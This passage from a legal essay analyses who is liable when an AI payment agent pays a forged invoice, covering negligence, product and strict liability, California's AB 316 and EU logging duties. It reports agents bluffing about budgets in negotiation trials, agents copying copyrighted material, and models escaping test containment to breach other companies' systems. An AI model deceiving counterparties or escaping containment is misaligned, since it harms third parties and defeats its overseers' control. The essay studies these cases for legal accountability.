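The presumption produces an odd result in the payment case. A court would have to presume that the agent intended to pay a fraudster, because that is a foreseeable consequence of paying new accounts without checking them. But this presumed intent would matter little. The company's responsibility would depend mainly on whether a reasonable company would have let the agent make such payments without approval. If the company would have required a second signature from a clerk paying 40,000 euros, it would struggle to explain why it required none from the agent. The log would be useful mainly for showing the approval setting and the warnings.

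*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes an objective standard for developers, the Reasonable Agent Standard. A court would look for specific features, such as points where the agent must check its instructions with the user, instead of judging whether the agent's output was reasonable. This would be easier for judges without technical training. But the standard requires a product's structure to enforce these checks, and in the payment case, customers could switch off the developer's approval step. The two sides would probably disagree about whether that step met the standard.

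### Attribution without legal status

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, also want people to remain responsible, but they think courts should take an agent's purposeful behaviour into account. They separate the question of whether an AI is a legal person from the question of who its actions should be attributed to. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to the company. A court could similarly treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the company that deployed the agent. The agent itself would have no rights or liability.

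Two experiments support the claim that agents behave purposefully. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In another 100 trials, two agents negotiated a software licence. They always reached agreement and regularly bluffed without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction, so other researchers should repeat them before a court relies on them.

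Gervais and Nay list five factors that favour treating conduct as intentional: the agent's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, its opacity, and a high-risk setting such as finance. In the payment case, several of these would support treating the transfer as the company's own deliberate payment, which would make it hard for the company to tell its bank that the agent had acted alone. But a deliberate payment can still be an honest mistake, so treating the payment as the company's own would not establish that the company had been careless with a client's money.

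Attribution would matter more in the licence negotiation. If the company's agent had lied to a supplier about the company's budget, the supplier could argue that the company had made the false statement, even if nobody at the company knew about it.

The argument relies partly on American rules that make employers liable for their employees' wrongs. It would be harder to use in England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks such liability requires a legal person to have committed the wrong. The argument also requires an identifiable person or company behind the agent, and some AI agents have none. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons, by contrast, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and question, as Shruti Rajagopalan points out in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

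Both theories make the company responsible in the payment case, but they rely on different parts of the log. Ayres and Balkin focus on the precautions people took. Gervais and Nay give more weight to traces and replays that show the agent pursuing a goal. They also use this evidence against deployers, because the better documented such behaviour becomes, the harder it is for a deployer to claim ignorance of the risk.

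### What the company knew

A company has actual knowledge of a fact if someone whose knowledge counts as the company's is aware of it. It has constructive knowledge if nobody was aware of the fact but reasonable systems would have revealed it. Wilful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation. According to Gervais and Nay, American criminal law treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

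The three near-misses in the payment case could fit any of these descriptions, depending on why nobody had read the records.

| What happened to the records | What the company probably had |
|---|---|
| A colleague told the manager what they contained, and the manager left approval off | Actual knowledge |
| They went to a folder that the accounts team was supposed to check every week | Constructive knowledge |
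| The manager suspected fraud and turned off the alerts to avoid hearing about it | Wilful blindness |
| The software kept them in a technical file that the manual did not mention | Possibly no knowledge of any kind |

Whether the manager knew about the warnings in the log affects how serious the company's fault was. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that recklessness requires awareness of a risk, whereas negligence requires only that the person should have been aware of it. Unread warnings alone therefore suggest negligence, but if the manager knew about them and carried on, they could support a finding of recklessness.

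Employees may have known about the attempts even if nobody read the log. Something must have prevented a loss on those three occasions. If an employee stopped the payments, that employee knew about the attempts, and a court may attribute this knowledge to the company. Some American courts also combine what different employees know. One person in accounts might know about the forged invoices while another in IT knows that approval is turned off. A court could then treat the company as knowing both facts, even though neither employee saw the danger. If the agent held the three payments without telling anybody, perhaps no employee knew anything that a court could attribute to the company.

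In the Law Commission's view, the agent's log entry about the mismatched bank details does not give the company knowledge of them, though a clerk who noticed them might well have. Ayres and Balkin are stricter when an agent makes a contract for a company, and would not let the company object that it didn't know what the agent was doing.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) measures a company's knowledge of a fact by how easily and reliably its systems can produce it. If a compliance officer could find a pattern with a simple search of the transaction logs, the company scores close to the maximum for knowledge of that pattern. The paper treats the ease of such a search as evidence of wilful blindness, which means deliberately choosing to remain ignorant rather than passively failing to inquire.

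If a company could easily have found a fact by searching its log, that is better evidence that it should have known the fact than that it did know. Otherwise, the company would be treated as knowing millions of facts that nobody had any reason to look for. To prove wilful blindness, a claimant would also need evidence that the company chose not to look, such as an email from the manager telling staff not to look into the warnings.

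A company can also accept responsibility for an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, which agency law calls ratification. The company must normally know the important facts. If the agent agreed to buy 500 extra chairs without permission, and the finance director reads the log and keeps the chairs, the company has probably ratified the purchase. It would be unlikely to ratify the fraudulent payment, and it could not ratify the agent's handling of near-misses that nobody knew about. But a manager who reads about the near-misses and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged has made a new decision, and the log may contain its date.

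*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) treats ratification as part of a continuing duty of care after deployment. Hilbert compares this to the duty of parents who learn that their child is bullying someone online. The parents may not be to blame for the first message, but a court has held that they have a duty to supervise the child once they know.

### How much of a log a company should read

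A court could not reasonably expect a large company to read everything its agents write. If the agents produce a million 12-word lines a day, reading them at 240 words a minute would take 50,000 minutes, or a full eight-hour day for about 104 people.

Random sampling takes less work but misses rare events. If three of 5,000 runs contain near-misses, a sample of 100 runs has only about a 6 per cent chance of including one. A reasonable company would concentrate on large payments and changed bank details, and have software search for known warning signs.

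Such a search takes seconds, but somebody has to follow up the results. If the agent notes a mismatch on 400 invoices a year and each takes ten minutes to check, that is about 67 hours of work, which at 40 euros an hour costs about 2,700 euros, much less than the single fraudulent payment.

Cheap automated review probably raises the standard of care, because whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on its cost. Gervais and Nay similarly argue that if practical tests are available and a company declines to use them in a high-risk setting, a court may infer that the company was aware of the danger.

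The company could object that the right search is obvious only in hindsight. Before the loss, it might have searched for duplicate invoices, unusual amounts or hundreds of other things. This objection is weaker if an AI model can read the logs with a general instruction to report anything a careful accounts manager would want to know. A million lines of 12 words each are about 16 million tokens. At an assumed price of one euro per million tokens, reading them would cost 16 euros a day.

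An automated reviewer will also miss some warnings and raise false alarms. If it flags 5,000 entries a week and staff read 50, the other 4,950 look worse in court than an ordinary unread log, because each was marked as a warning. Companies might then prefer not to review their logs at all. Constructive knowledge reduces this incentive, because a company that never looks can still be liable for what a reasonable review would have found. Courts would also have to give companies credit for a sensible review system, even when it missed something.

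### The responsibility gap

If an agent does something that nobody intended, knew about or could have predicted, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can develop behaviour that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine cannot bear the blame.

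Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the gap widens when agents create other agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is poor evidence of knowledge or wilful blindness. The developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool. A complete log would show which agent copied what, but it would not prove that the user knew about the copying at the time.

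Hilbert denies that current AI systems create such a gap, because people chose what the system should optimise and what data to train it on, and others decided where to deploy it and what to ask of it. The chain of human intentions may weaken, but it would break only if a system could replace its own goals with ones that no human input had shaped.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the die, though nobody chooses a particular roll. If someone rolls an ordinary die five times, it lands on six every time in about one of 7,776 attempts. If that sequence caused an injury, a manufacturer whose customers made a million attempts should expect about 129 injuries, even though it could not predict who would be hurt.

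This is a good answer when the type of harm is foreseeable and only its details are surprising. It is less convincing when nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm. Tracing an outcome to someone's intentional choice does not show that they deserve blame for it, and Hilbert accepts that unforeseeability reduces culpability.

Gervais and Nay look for blame earlier, in the decision to deploy the agent. A company that knowingly releases a poorly controlled agent into a high-risk setting may be reckless, even if nobody predicted the particular harm. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards could also allow compensation without proof of a guilty mind, but they don't establish that anyone deserves moral blame.

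The payment case shows little sign of a gap, because somebody switched off approval and nobody read the warnings. Suppose instead that approval was on, there had been no near-misses, the agent had passed sensible tests, and an unknown flaw made the approval screen show the old account number. Then perhaps only the fraudster would deserve blame. The law would still have to decide who bears the loss, as it does in other familiar kinds of accident.

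### The first incident and the next

After the loss, anybody can find the line about the bank details and see what it meant. If this had been the agent's first such mistake, the company would have learned of the problem only afterwards, since the line appeared just before the money left. But once it has that log, a company that leaves the agent unchanged can no longer say that it had no reason to expect the same behaviour with the next forged invoice.

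Similarly, the law often holds animal owners liable without further proof of fault if they knew that a particular animal was dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents, so that a user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would be responsible for later harm. The paper acknowledges that a user may not know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only randomly and sporadically.

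Replays can help with this difficulty if the misbehaviour is common. After the first near-miss, the company could have rerun the agent 100 times without the human approval step and found that it paid in about 62 of them, which would have shown a tendency rather than a single odd event.

Rare behaviour is harder to detect. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something at least once, an investigator needs roughly:

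number of runs = 3 / probability per run

If an agent makes a dangerous mistake on average once in 10,000 invoices, it takes about 30,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A company that pays 50 invoices a day, 250 days a year, would need more than two years to process that many. A developer with 1,000 such customers would see that many in less than a day if it had access to their logs. The developer may therefore have reason to expect a mistake that the customer who suffers it has never seen.

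A first incident can also be foreseeable without an earlier log. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, which is about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. Businesses knew about forged invoices long before they had AI agents, so the company in the payment case had some reason to expect the fraud even before the first near-miss. The near-misses added evidence that its own agent was a target.

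That evidence was useful only if somebody had time to act on it. If the third near-miss occurred an hour before the loss, even a careful company with daily reviews might have missed it. In the payment case, the warnings appeared in earlier weeks, so the company had time to read them and switch approval back on.

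## What the log changes under each liability rule

A company that reads about near-misses and still leaves approval switched off makes its legal position much worse only if its liability depends on carelessness. Some liability rules don't require carelessness, and under those rules much of the log has no bearing on whether the victim gets paid.

In the original payment case, the company lost its own money. The rules are easier to compare if we suppose instead that the 40,000 euros belonged to a client, who could sue the company, one of its employees, the developer or the fraudster. The fraudster is liable under every rule but has disappeared with the money, so the client will seek compensation from the others.

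### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove that somebody was careless, and almost anything in the log may help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar factors without the algebra.

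A log can supply realistic values for P and L. Suppose again that the agent notes mismatched bank details on 400 invoices a year and that four of them are forgeries, each for 40,000 euros. If it pays forgeries 62 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 4 × 0.62 × 40,000 = 99,200 euros a year. Checking all 400 invoices would cost about 2,700 euros, so the company was careless not to check them and would probably have to pay the client.

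The developer is harder to hold liable because the client has no contract with it and has suffered a purely financial loss, for which negligence law often gives no claim. However, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement finds that software updates could support an assumed duty of care by an application developer, a finding that A&O Shearman's *AI liability* singles out as surprising. If the log showed that the developer had replaced the agent's model a week before the payment, the client could argue that the developer was still looking after the product and should have done so carefully.

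According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. The developer in the payment case would answer that the manager chose to take the human out of the process.

In the United States, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about the foreseeable risks of autonomous operation. The most useful log entry for such a claim might record what the settings page displayed when the manager switched approval off.

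### Liability for a defective product

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets consumers claim compensation for defective products without proving fault. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* project page, the Act covers personal injury and certain property damage. Stolen money is neither, so the client would get nothing from the developer under the Act, whatever the log contained.

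If a legislature extended the rule to cover the loss, the client would have to prove that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The focus would shift largely from what the developer's staff knew to how the agent behaved.

The idea of a defect is hard to apply to behaviour. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reports the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc's argument that the traditional defect test suits products with static conditions, and that the law can hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour. A cracked brake disc is cracked at every inspection, but the payment agent paid the forged invoice in only 62 of 100 replays.

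A court would need a benchmark for this rate. If careful clerks paid 5 in 100 such invoices and competing agents paid 10, an agent that paid 62 would look defective. If competing agents paid 55, the developer could argue that nobody was entitled to expect much better. The developer would also point out that its product came with an approval step, which kept payments to 4 in 100 until the customer turned it off.

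American courts distinguish design defects, which affect every copy of a product, from manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a safer alternative was available. A replay could test an alternative, such as a version of the agent that always holds payments to new accounts. Herbosch finds that the distinction does not fit AI neatly and argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The client would then not have to propose an alternative design, but the evidence would be in the developer's training records, not in the log of the run.

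A claimant may not reach these questions, because the software may not count as a product. Duffourc notes that an online gambling application was a product in one American state but not in another. In the UK, the Law Commission has provisionally proposed defining products to include software and AI systems, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. A developer with good logs could use them to rebut the presumption or to argue that the difficulties were not exceptional.

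### Answering for the agent as for an employee

An employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness at work even if it chose, trained and supervised the clerk well. If courts treated agents like employees, the company's review system and the unread near-misses would be irrelevant to the client's claim. The client would have to prove that the payment was part of the agent's job and that a human clerk who made it would have been careless. The agent's permissions and instructions are evidence on the first point, and its note about the bank details is evidence on the second.

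English law does not go this far, but SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that employers may still be liable for staff who use an AI. The client would have to find a careless human, so the log entry naming whoever changed the approval setting would matter more than anything the agent wrote. Under this rule, a company that replaces its clerks with agents is liable for the mistakes of fewer employees. The client can still claim that the company itself was negligent, but has to prove it.

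American agency law leaves more room for argument. The law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives, from apparent authority, which exists when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorised. Suppose the company set an internal limit of 5,000 euros but told its bank to accept the agent's instructions. The log would prove the payment exceeded the limit, but the bank might still be entitled to rely on what the company told it.

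A user's permission may also not be enough to authorise an agent to enter a site. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by an online marketplace against the developer of an agent that shopped through customers' accounts. A district court provisionally ordered the agent to stop, and rejected the argument that a user's authorisation to enter a site necessarily extends to the user's agent. The order is on hold pending an appeal. If the court of appeal agrees with the district court, a log proving the user's consent would not help the developer much.

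### Strict liability

People who use dynamite have to compensate anyone they injure, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. To win under such a rule, the client would need to prove little more than that the agent made the payment. A bank statement and the agent's payment record might be enough.

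Strict liability differs most from negligence when precautions cost more than the losses they would prevent. Suppose a flaw in the agent would cause a 40,000-euro loss once in a hundred years, for an expected loss of 400 euros a year, and the only way to catch it would cost 2,700 euros a year. Leaving the flaw alone is not careless, so the client bears the loss under negligence but is compensated under strict liability. The log could determine the outcome of the negligence case, but the client would hardly need it under strict liability.

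A strict rule also has to specify who pays. Weil would make developers pay. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead puts responsibility on whoever runs the model. Google, for example, would be responsible for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware. Under that proposal, the most important record in the payment case might be the one showing whose machines ran the model.

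In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Paying invoices is also much less dangerous than blasting rock, so the payment agent would be a poor test case for Weil's argument.

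| Rule | Log facts that matter most to the client | Log facts that mostly drop out | Who probably pays the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Approval setting, near-misses, updates, warnings shown to the manager | Few | The company, and the developer only if it owed the client a duty |
| Defective product | The agent's behaviour, its version, replays | What the manager and the developer's staff knew | The developer, if the law covers this kind of loss |
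| Vicarious liability | Permissions, instructions, the careless act itself | How well the company supervised | The company |
| Strict liability | The payment | Almost everything else | Whoever the rule names |

### Who bears the loss in the end

When the company and the developer are both liable, whichever one pays the client can often claim a contribution from the other. For example, if a court uses the log to put 70 per cent of the responsibility on the company and 30 per cent on the developer, a company that has paid the client in full could claim 30 per cent of that payment from the developer.

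| Who pays the client first | Paid to client | Recovered from the other company | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 40,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 28,000 euros |
| The developer | 40,000 euros | 28,000 euros | 12,000 euros |

The company loses 28,000 euros either way. The client needs the log less when a rule depends less on fault, but the two companies still need it to settle how they share the loss. All the facts that had become irrelevant to the client, such as the unread near-misses and the unannounced update, matter again when the companies divide it.

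A contract can reduce or eliminate what a deployer gains from even an excellent log. If the developer's terms cap its liability at 6,000 euros, the company recovers at most 6,000 instead of 12,000 and bears the remaining 34,000. If the terms require the company, as the customer, to cover all claims, it may bear the full 40,000. In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argued that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and not in the best position to prevent harm.

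Strict liability could also make companies more willing to keep detailed records. Under negligence, a log may supply the evidence that makes its owner liable. A company that has to pay whether or not it was careless has less to lose from the log, and may need it to recover money from someone else.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *AB 316* has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, so it covers developers, deployers and users. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, and the payment agent easily fits.

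Under the law, a claimant still has to prove every part of the claim. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defendants may raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

| What the company might argue in the payment case | Position under AB 316 | Log evidence that could support it |
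|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided to pay on its own" | Barred | None would help |
| "Approval would not have stopped this payment" | Allowed, as causation | Replays, and how staff handled earlier approvals |
| "Nobody could have expected this" | Allowed, as foreseeability | Test results and an absence of earlier warnings |
| "The developer changed the model without telling us" | Allowed, as comparative fault | Version records |

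The first and third arguments can sound alike. A company that says "no test had ever revealed this behaviour" is making a legally permitted argument about its own knowledge, but its evidence will be about an agent that did something nobody told it to do. A judge will probably have to decide whether the company is explaining why it took no further precautions or merely blaming the agent. Either way, the near-misses make the company's argument weak.

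Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and traces it to arguments like Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025), a supporter argued that the bill only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. If so, AB 316 will change few verdicts, though it may save claimants from arguing the point in each case. *Acting with AI* observes that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

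### The moral crumple zone

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the agent, but they can still blame each other's staff. Mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment often moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim once they were told that an AI could not bear fault. The person blamed instead may have had very little control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open. The operators thought it was closed because of a light on the control panel, but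 the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

A decision log can create the same problem. Suppose approval had been on, and a junior clerk had to approve 480 payments in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. The screen displayed the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number. The only person named in the log is the clerk, who clicked "approve" at 14:02. The log doesn't name the people who designed the screen or set the workload, because they made those decisions long before the run and there was no reason for the software to record them.

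If the clerk was careless, the employer would probably have to pay the client, so the clerk is more likely to be fired than to have to pay the 40,000 euros. The click also affects the dispute between the companies, because the developer can argue that a human reviewed the payment and that the employer is liable for that person's mistakes. To prevent a misleading result, the log would need to record what the screen displayed, how long it was open, how many payments were waiting and whether the clerk had a practical way to refuse.

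Lawmakers can also directly move liability away from the nearest human. The think tank interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. An equivalent rule for payment agents would have to account for customers who raise the agent's autonomy themselves by changing a setting.

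### Regulators and a German court

British regulators have so far relied on existing law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing laws and regulations apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as people use more of them. In a DRCF letter of 16 November, the regulators told ministers what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

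The forum, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, also says that greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the ICO, the data protection regulator, made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent agent tests, and that one of its directors said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". That statement is close to the principle behind AB 316. However, the ICO has found nobody in breach, and it has told the government that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with parts of data protection law.

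A German court took a similar position in June 2026, in a case about an AI's words rather than its actions. Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that the court found Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, and held that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier places the case in an old dispute over whether an internet company is more like a telephone company, which is not liable for what callers say, or a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints.

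On that reasoning, a claimant doesn't need a log to connect the output to the company. If a court took the same view of agents, the payment would be the company's own act regardless of what the reasoning trace contained. The court would still have to decide whether the act was wrongful, because paying an invoice, unlike publishing a falsehood, is usually harmless.

### The case against new rules

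The taskforce concludes that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion for tort law, and attributes the opposite view to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. Patients have long had to prove that a treatment injured them when nobody could be sure how they would have fared without it, and courts have developed ways to handle this. Herbosch thinks tort law needs targeted refinements for AI, mainly for very complex systems and for those that benefit many people besides their users. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from such a system but could charge for only some of the benefit might not release it, even if it would do more good than harm.

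An article in Lawfare argues that developers should tell users about an agent's limitations, and that users who can understand the risks should be liable for deploying it. If developers were liable instead, they might keep imperfect but useful tools off the market. This argument applies well to the company in the payment case, which understood invoices better than the developer did and had been warned three times, but not to a private person with a complicated shopping agent.

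Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, tells Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of the regulating while Washington is gridlocked. Calo adds that negligence law has already pushed companies to improve their computer security.

These arguments are strongest when one company deploys one agent for a familiar task, and weaker when the party that could best have prevented the harm owes the victim nothing. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the developers of models. The payment case has such a gap, because the client may have no claim against the developer, and the company's contract may cap the developer's liability at a small sum. A log that proved a serious flaw in the model would then hardly affect who paid.

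### Proposals for new rules

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether current American law covers rogue agents. If it doesn't, those lawsuits would have little legal basis. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) raises the same doubt and proposes changes that would make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

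Kevin Frazier objects that the norms of AI are too new for courts to apply, and that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies that the federal moratorium on state AI regulation Frazier supported would replace the accountability now emerging with a vacuum. Strict liability would partly avoid Frazier's first problem, since a court that does not ask whether a developer was careful needs no settled norms of care. It would not help small developers, who could least afford the damages.

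*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares liability with two alternatives. The first would give companies immunity if they took measures such as independent audits and disclosure. Companies could then share logs without handing evidence to claimants, but the client in the payment case would have nobody to sue. The second is a no-fault fund, which would pay the client quickly without blaming anyone. Companies would have less reason to improve, though, unless those with worse records had to pay more into the fund. ARI thinks the main task is deciding how to combine the approaches.

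A more unusual proposal would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* supports designing agents to refuse illegal actions, but points out that an agent can't currently break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. If agents had duties, a log could show that one had breached them, and courts might then have the wrongful act that vicarious liability requires. Lawmakers would still have to decide which company would be held responsible for the breach.

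### Systems of many agents

Most of these rules assume that one company built the agent and another deployed it. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that systems of several agents already don't fit this assumption. A coordinating agent may divide a task and pick specialist agents from other companies while it runs, so no human chooses the combination.

Suppose company X's agent receives the forged invoice and asks company Y's agent to verify the account. Y's agent asks company Z's agent whether the account exists. Z's agent correctly replies that it does, Y's agent reports the account as "verified", and X's agent pays. Each answer was defensible on its own, but the loss occurred because "verified" meant only that the account existed, and X's agent took it to mean more.

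Srinivasan identifies a problem under each of three doctrines. Product liability has rules for component parts, but they are written for manufacturers that choose their parts in advance, and X never specified Y or Z. Vicarious liability requires someone who authorised the act, and the company that deployed X's agent may not know that the others exist. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly responsible, but the client has to show what each contributed, and few systems record what agents pass to one another.

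Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. All three probably do under its wording, since each developed an AI that allegedly caused the harm. But each can still blame the other two under the comparative fault provision, and a court without a record of the messages would have little basis for choosing among them.

Srinivasan's remedy has three parts: a log entry at every handoff between agents, an identity standard that links each agent to its developer, and a rule for dividing liability. The choice of rule matters if one company can't pay. Suppose a court finds company X 50 per cent responsible, company Y 30 per cent and company Z 20 per cent, and Z is bankrupt.

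- If each company owes only its own share, the client recovers 32,000 of the 40,000 euros.
- If all three are jointly liable, the client can recover the full 40,000 from X or Y.
- If the law presumes that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible, X pays unless it can rebut the presumption.

The presumption gives X a strong reason to log every handoff, because nobody else will do it for X. It could also be harsh, since X may have no way to inspect the agents that its agent selected.

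### Harm during testing

An agent can also harm third parties before it is sold. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during tests in 2026 and breached other companies' systems, and that nobody can yet say who is liable.

In such cases, the victim has no contract with the developer, there is no separate deployer to sue, and a model that the developer has not yet supplied to anybody may fall outside product liability. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model in a California court, but the victim would still need a claim, which under current law will usually be negligence. The victim would then have to show what the developer's staff expected, how they isolated the test and when they noticed the escape. Strict liability would make most of that evidence unnecessary.

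Victims are therefore least likely to have the log under the rule that depends on it most. In the payment case, the client could at least get some records from the company and the bank. After an escape during testing, the victim has records of the intrusion, while the developer has the instructions, reasoning trace, safeguards and staff messages.

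## Duties to keep and hand over logs, and what follows when they are missing

A claimant can use a log only if somebody kept it and the law can make them hand it over. As of late 2026, EU law includes a duty to keep logs, but the duty does not yet apply. American courts have strong powers to obtain existing records but mostly leave companies to decide which records to create.

### The EU's logging duties

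The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are covered by a list of uses in an annex. The list includes areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. An agent that decides whether a bank should lend money to an individual is high-risk. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices almost certainly isn't, so the Act would not require the company in the payment case to keep any log.

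Several related duties cover the bank's agent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of most of them.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Developer | Keep the technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
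| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | Developer | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | Developer | Investigate serious incidents, and not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities | 2 August 2026 |
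| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and postponed the logging duties because the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the logging duties now start on 2 August 2028.

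The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act and started on time. For 16 months, a woman whose bank rejects her loan application can therefore demand an explanation, but the Act does not require anyone to have kept the records behind the decision. Banking rules may require some records, but lawmakers did not write those rules to show why an AI agent did something.

The explanation can be fairly general. *Article 86*, in the Commission's official text on the AI Act Service Desk, requires the bank to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank could answer that its agent scored the application, an employee confirmed the result, and existing debts were the main reason. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable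 people to challenge decisions effectively. If the agent had counted the debts of someone with the same name, the applicant could discover this only by learning which debts the agent had retrieved. Mahale reads Article 86 as giving no right to that kind of detail about how the system produced its output.

The Act also sets no minimum contents for logs, except those of remote biometric identification systems, such as ones that recognise faces in a crowd. Logs of these systems must show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Logs of other high-risk systems must help people identify risks, detect major changes and monitor the system in use. Mahale points out that a developer could log enough for all these purposes and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call determined a disputed decision.

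Six months is also a short time. If the bank rejects an application in January and deletes the log in July, an applicant who discovers the mistake in September can no longer get the log. But the Act requires the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a bank should keep its logs longer.

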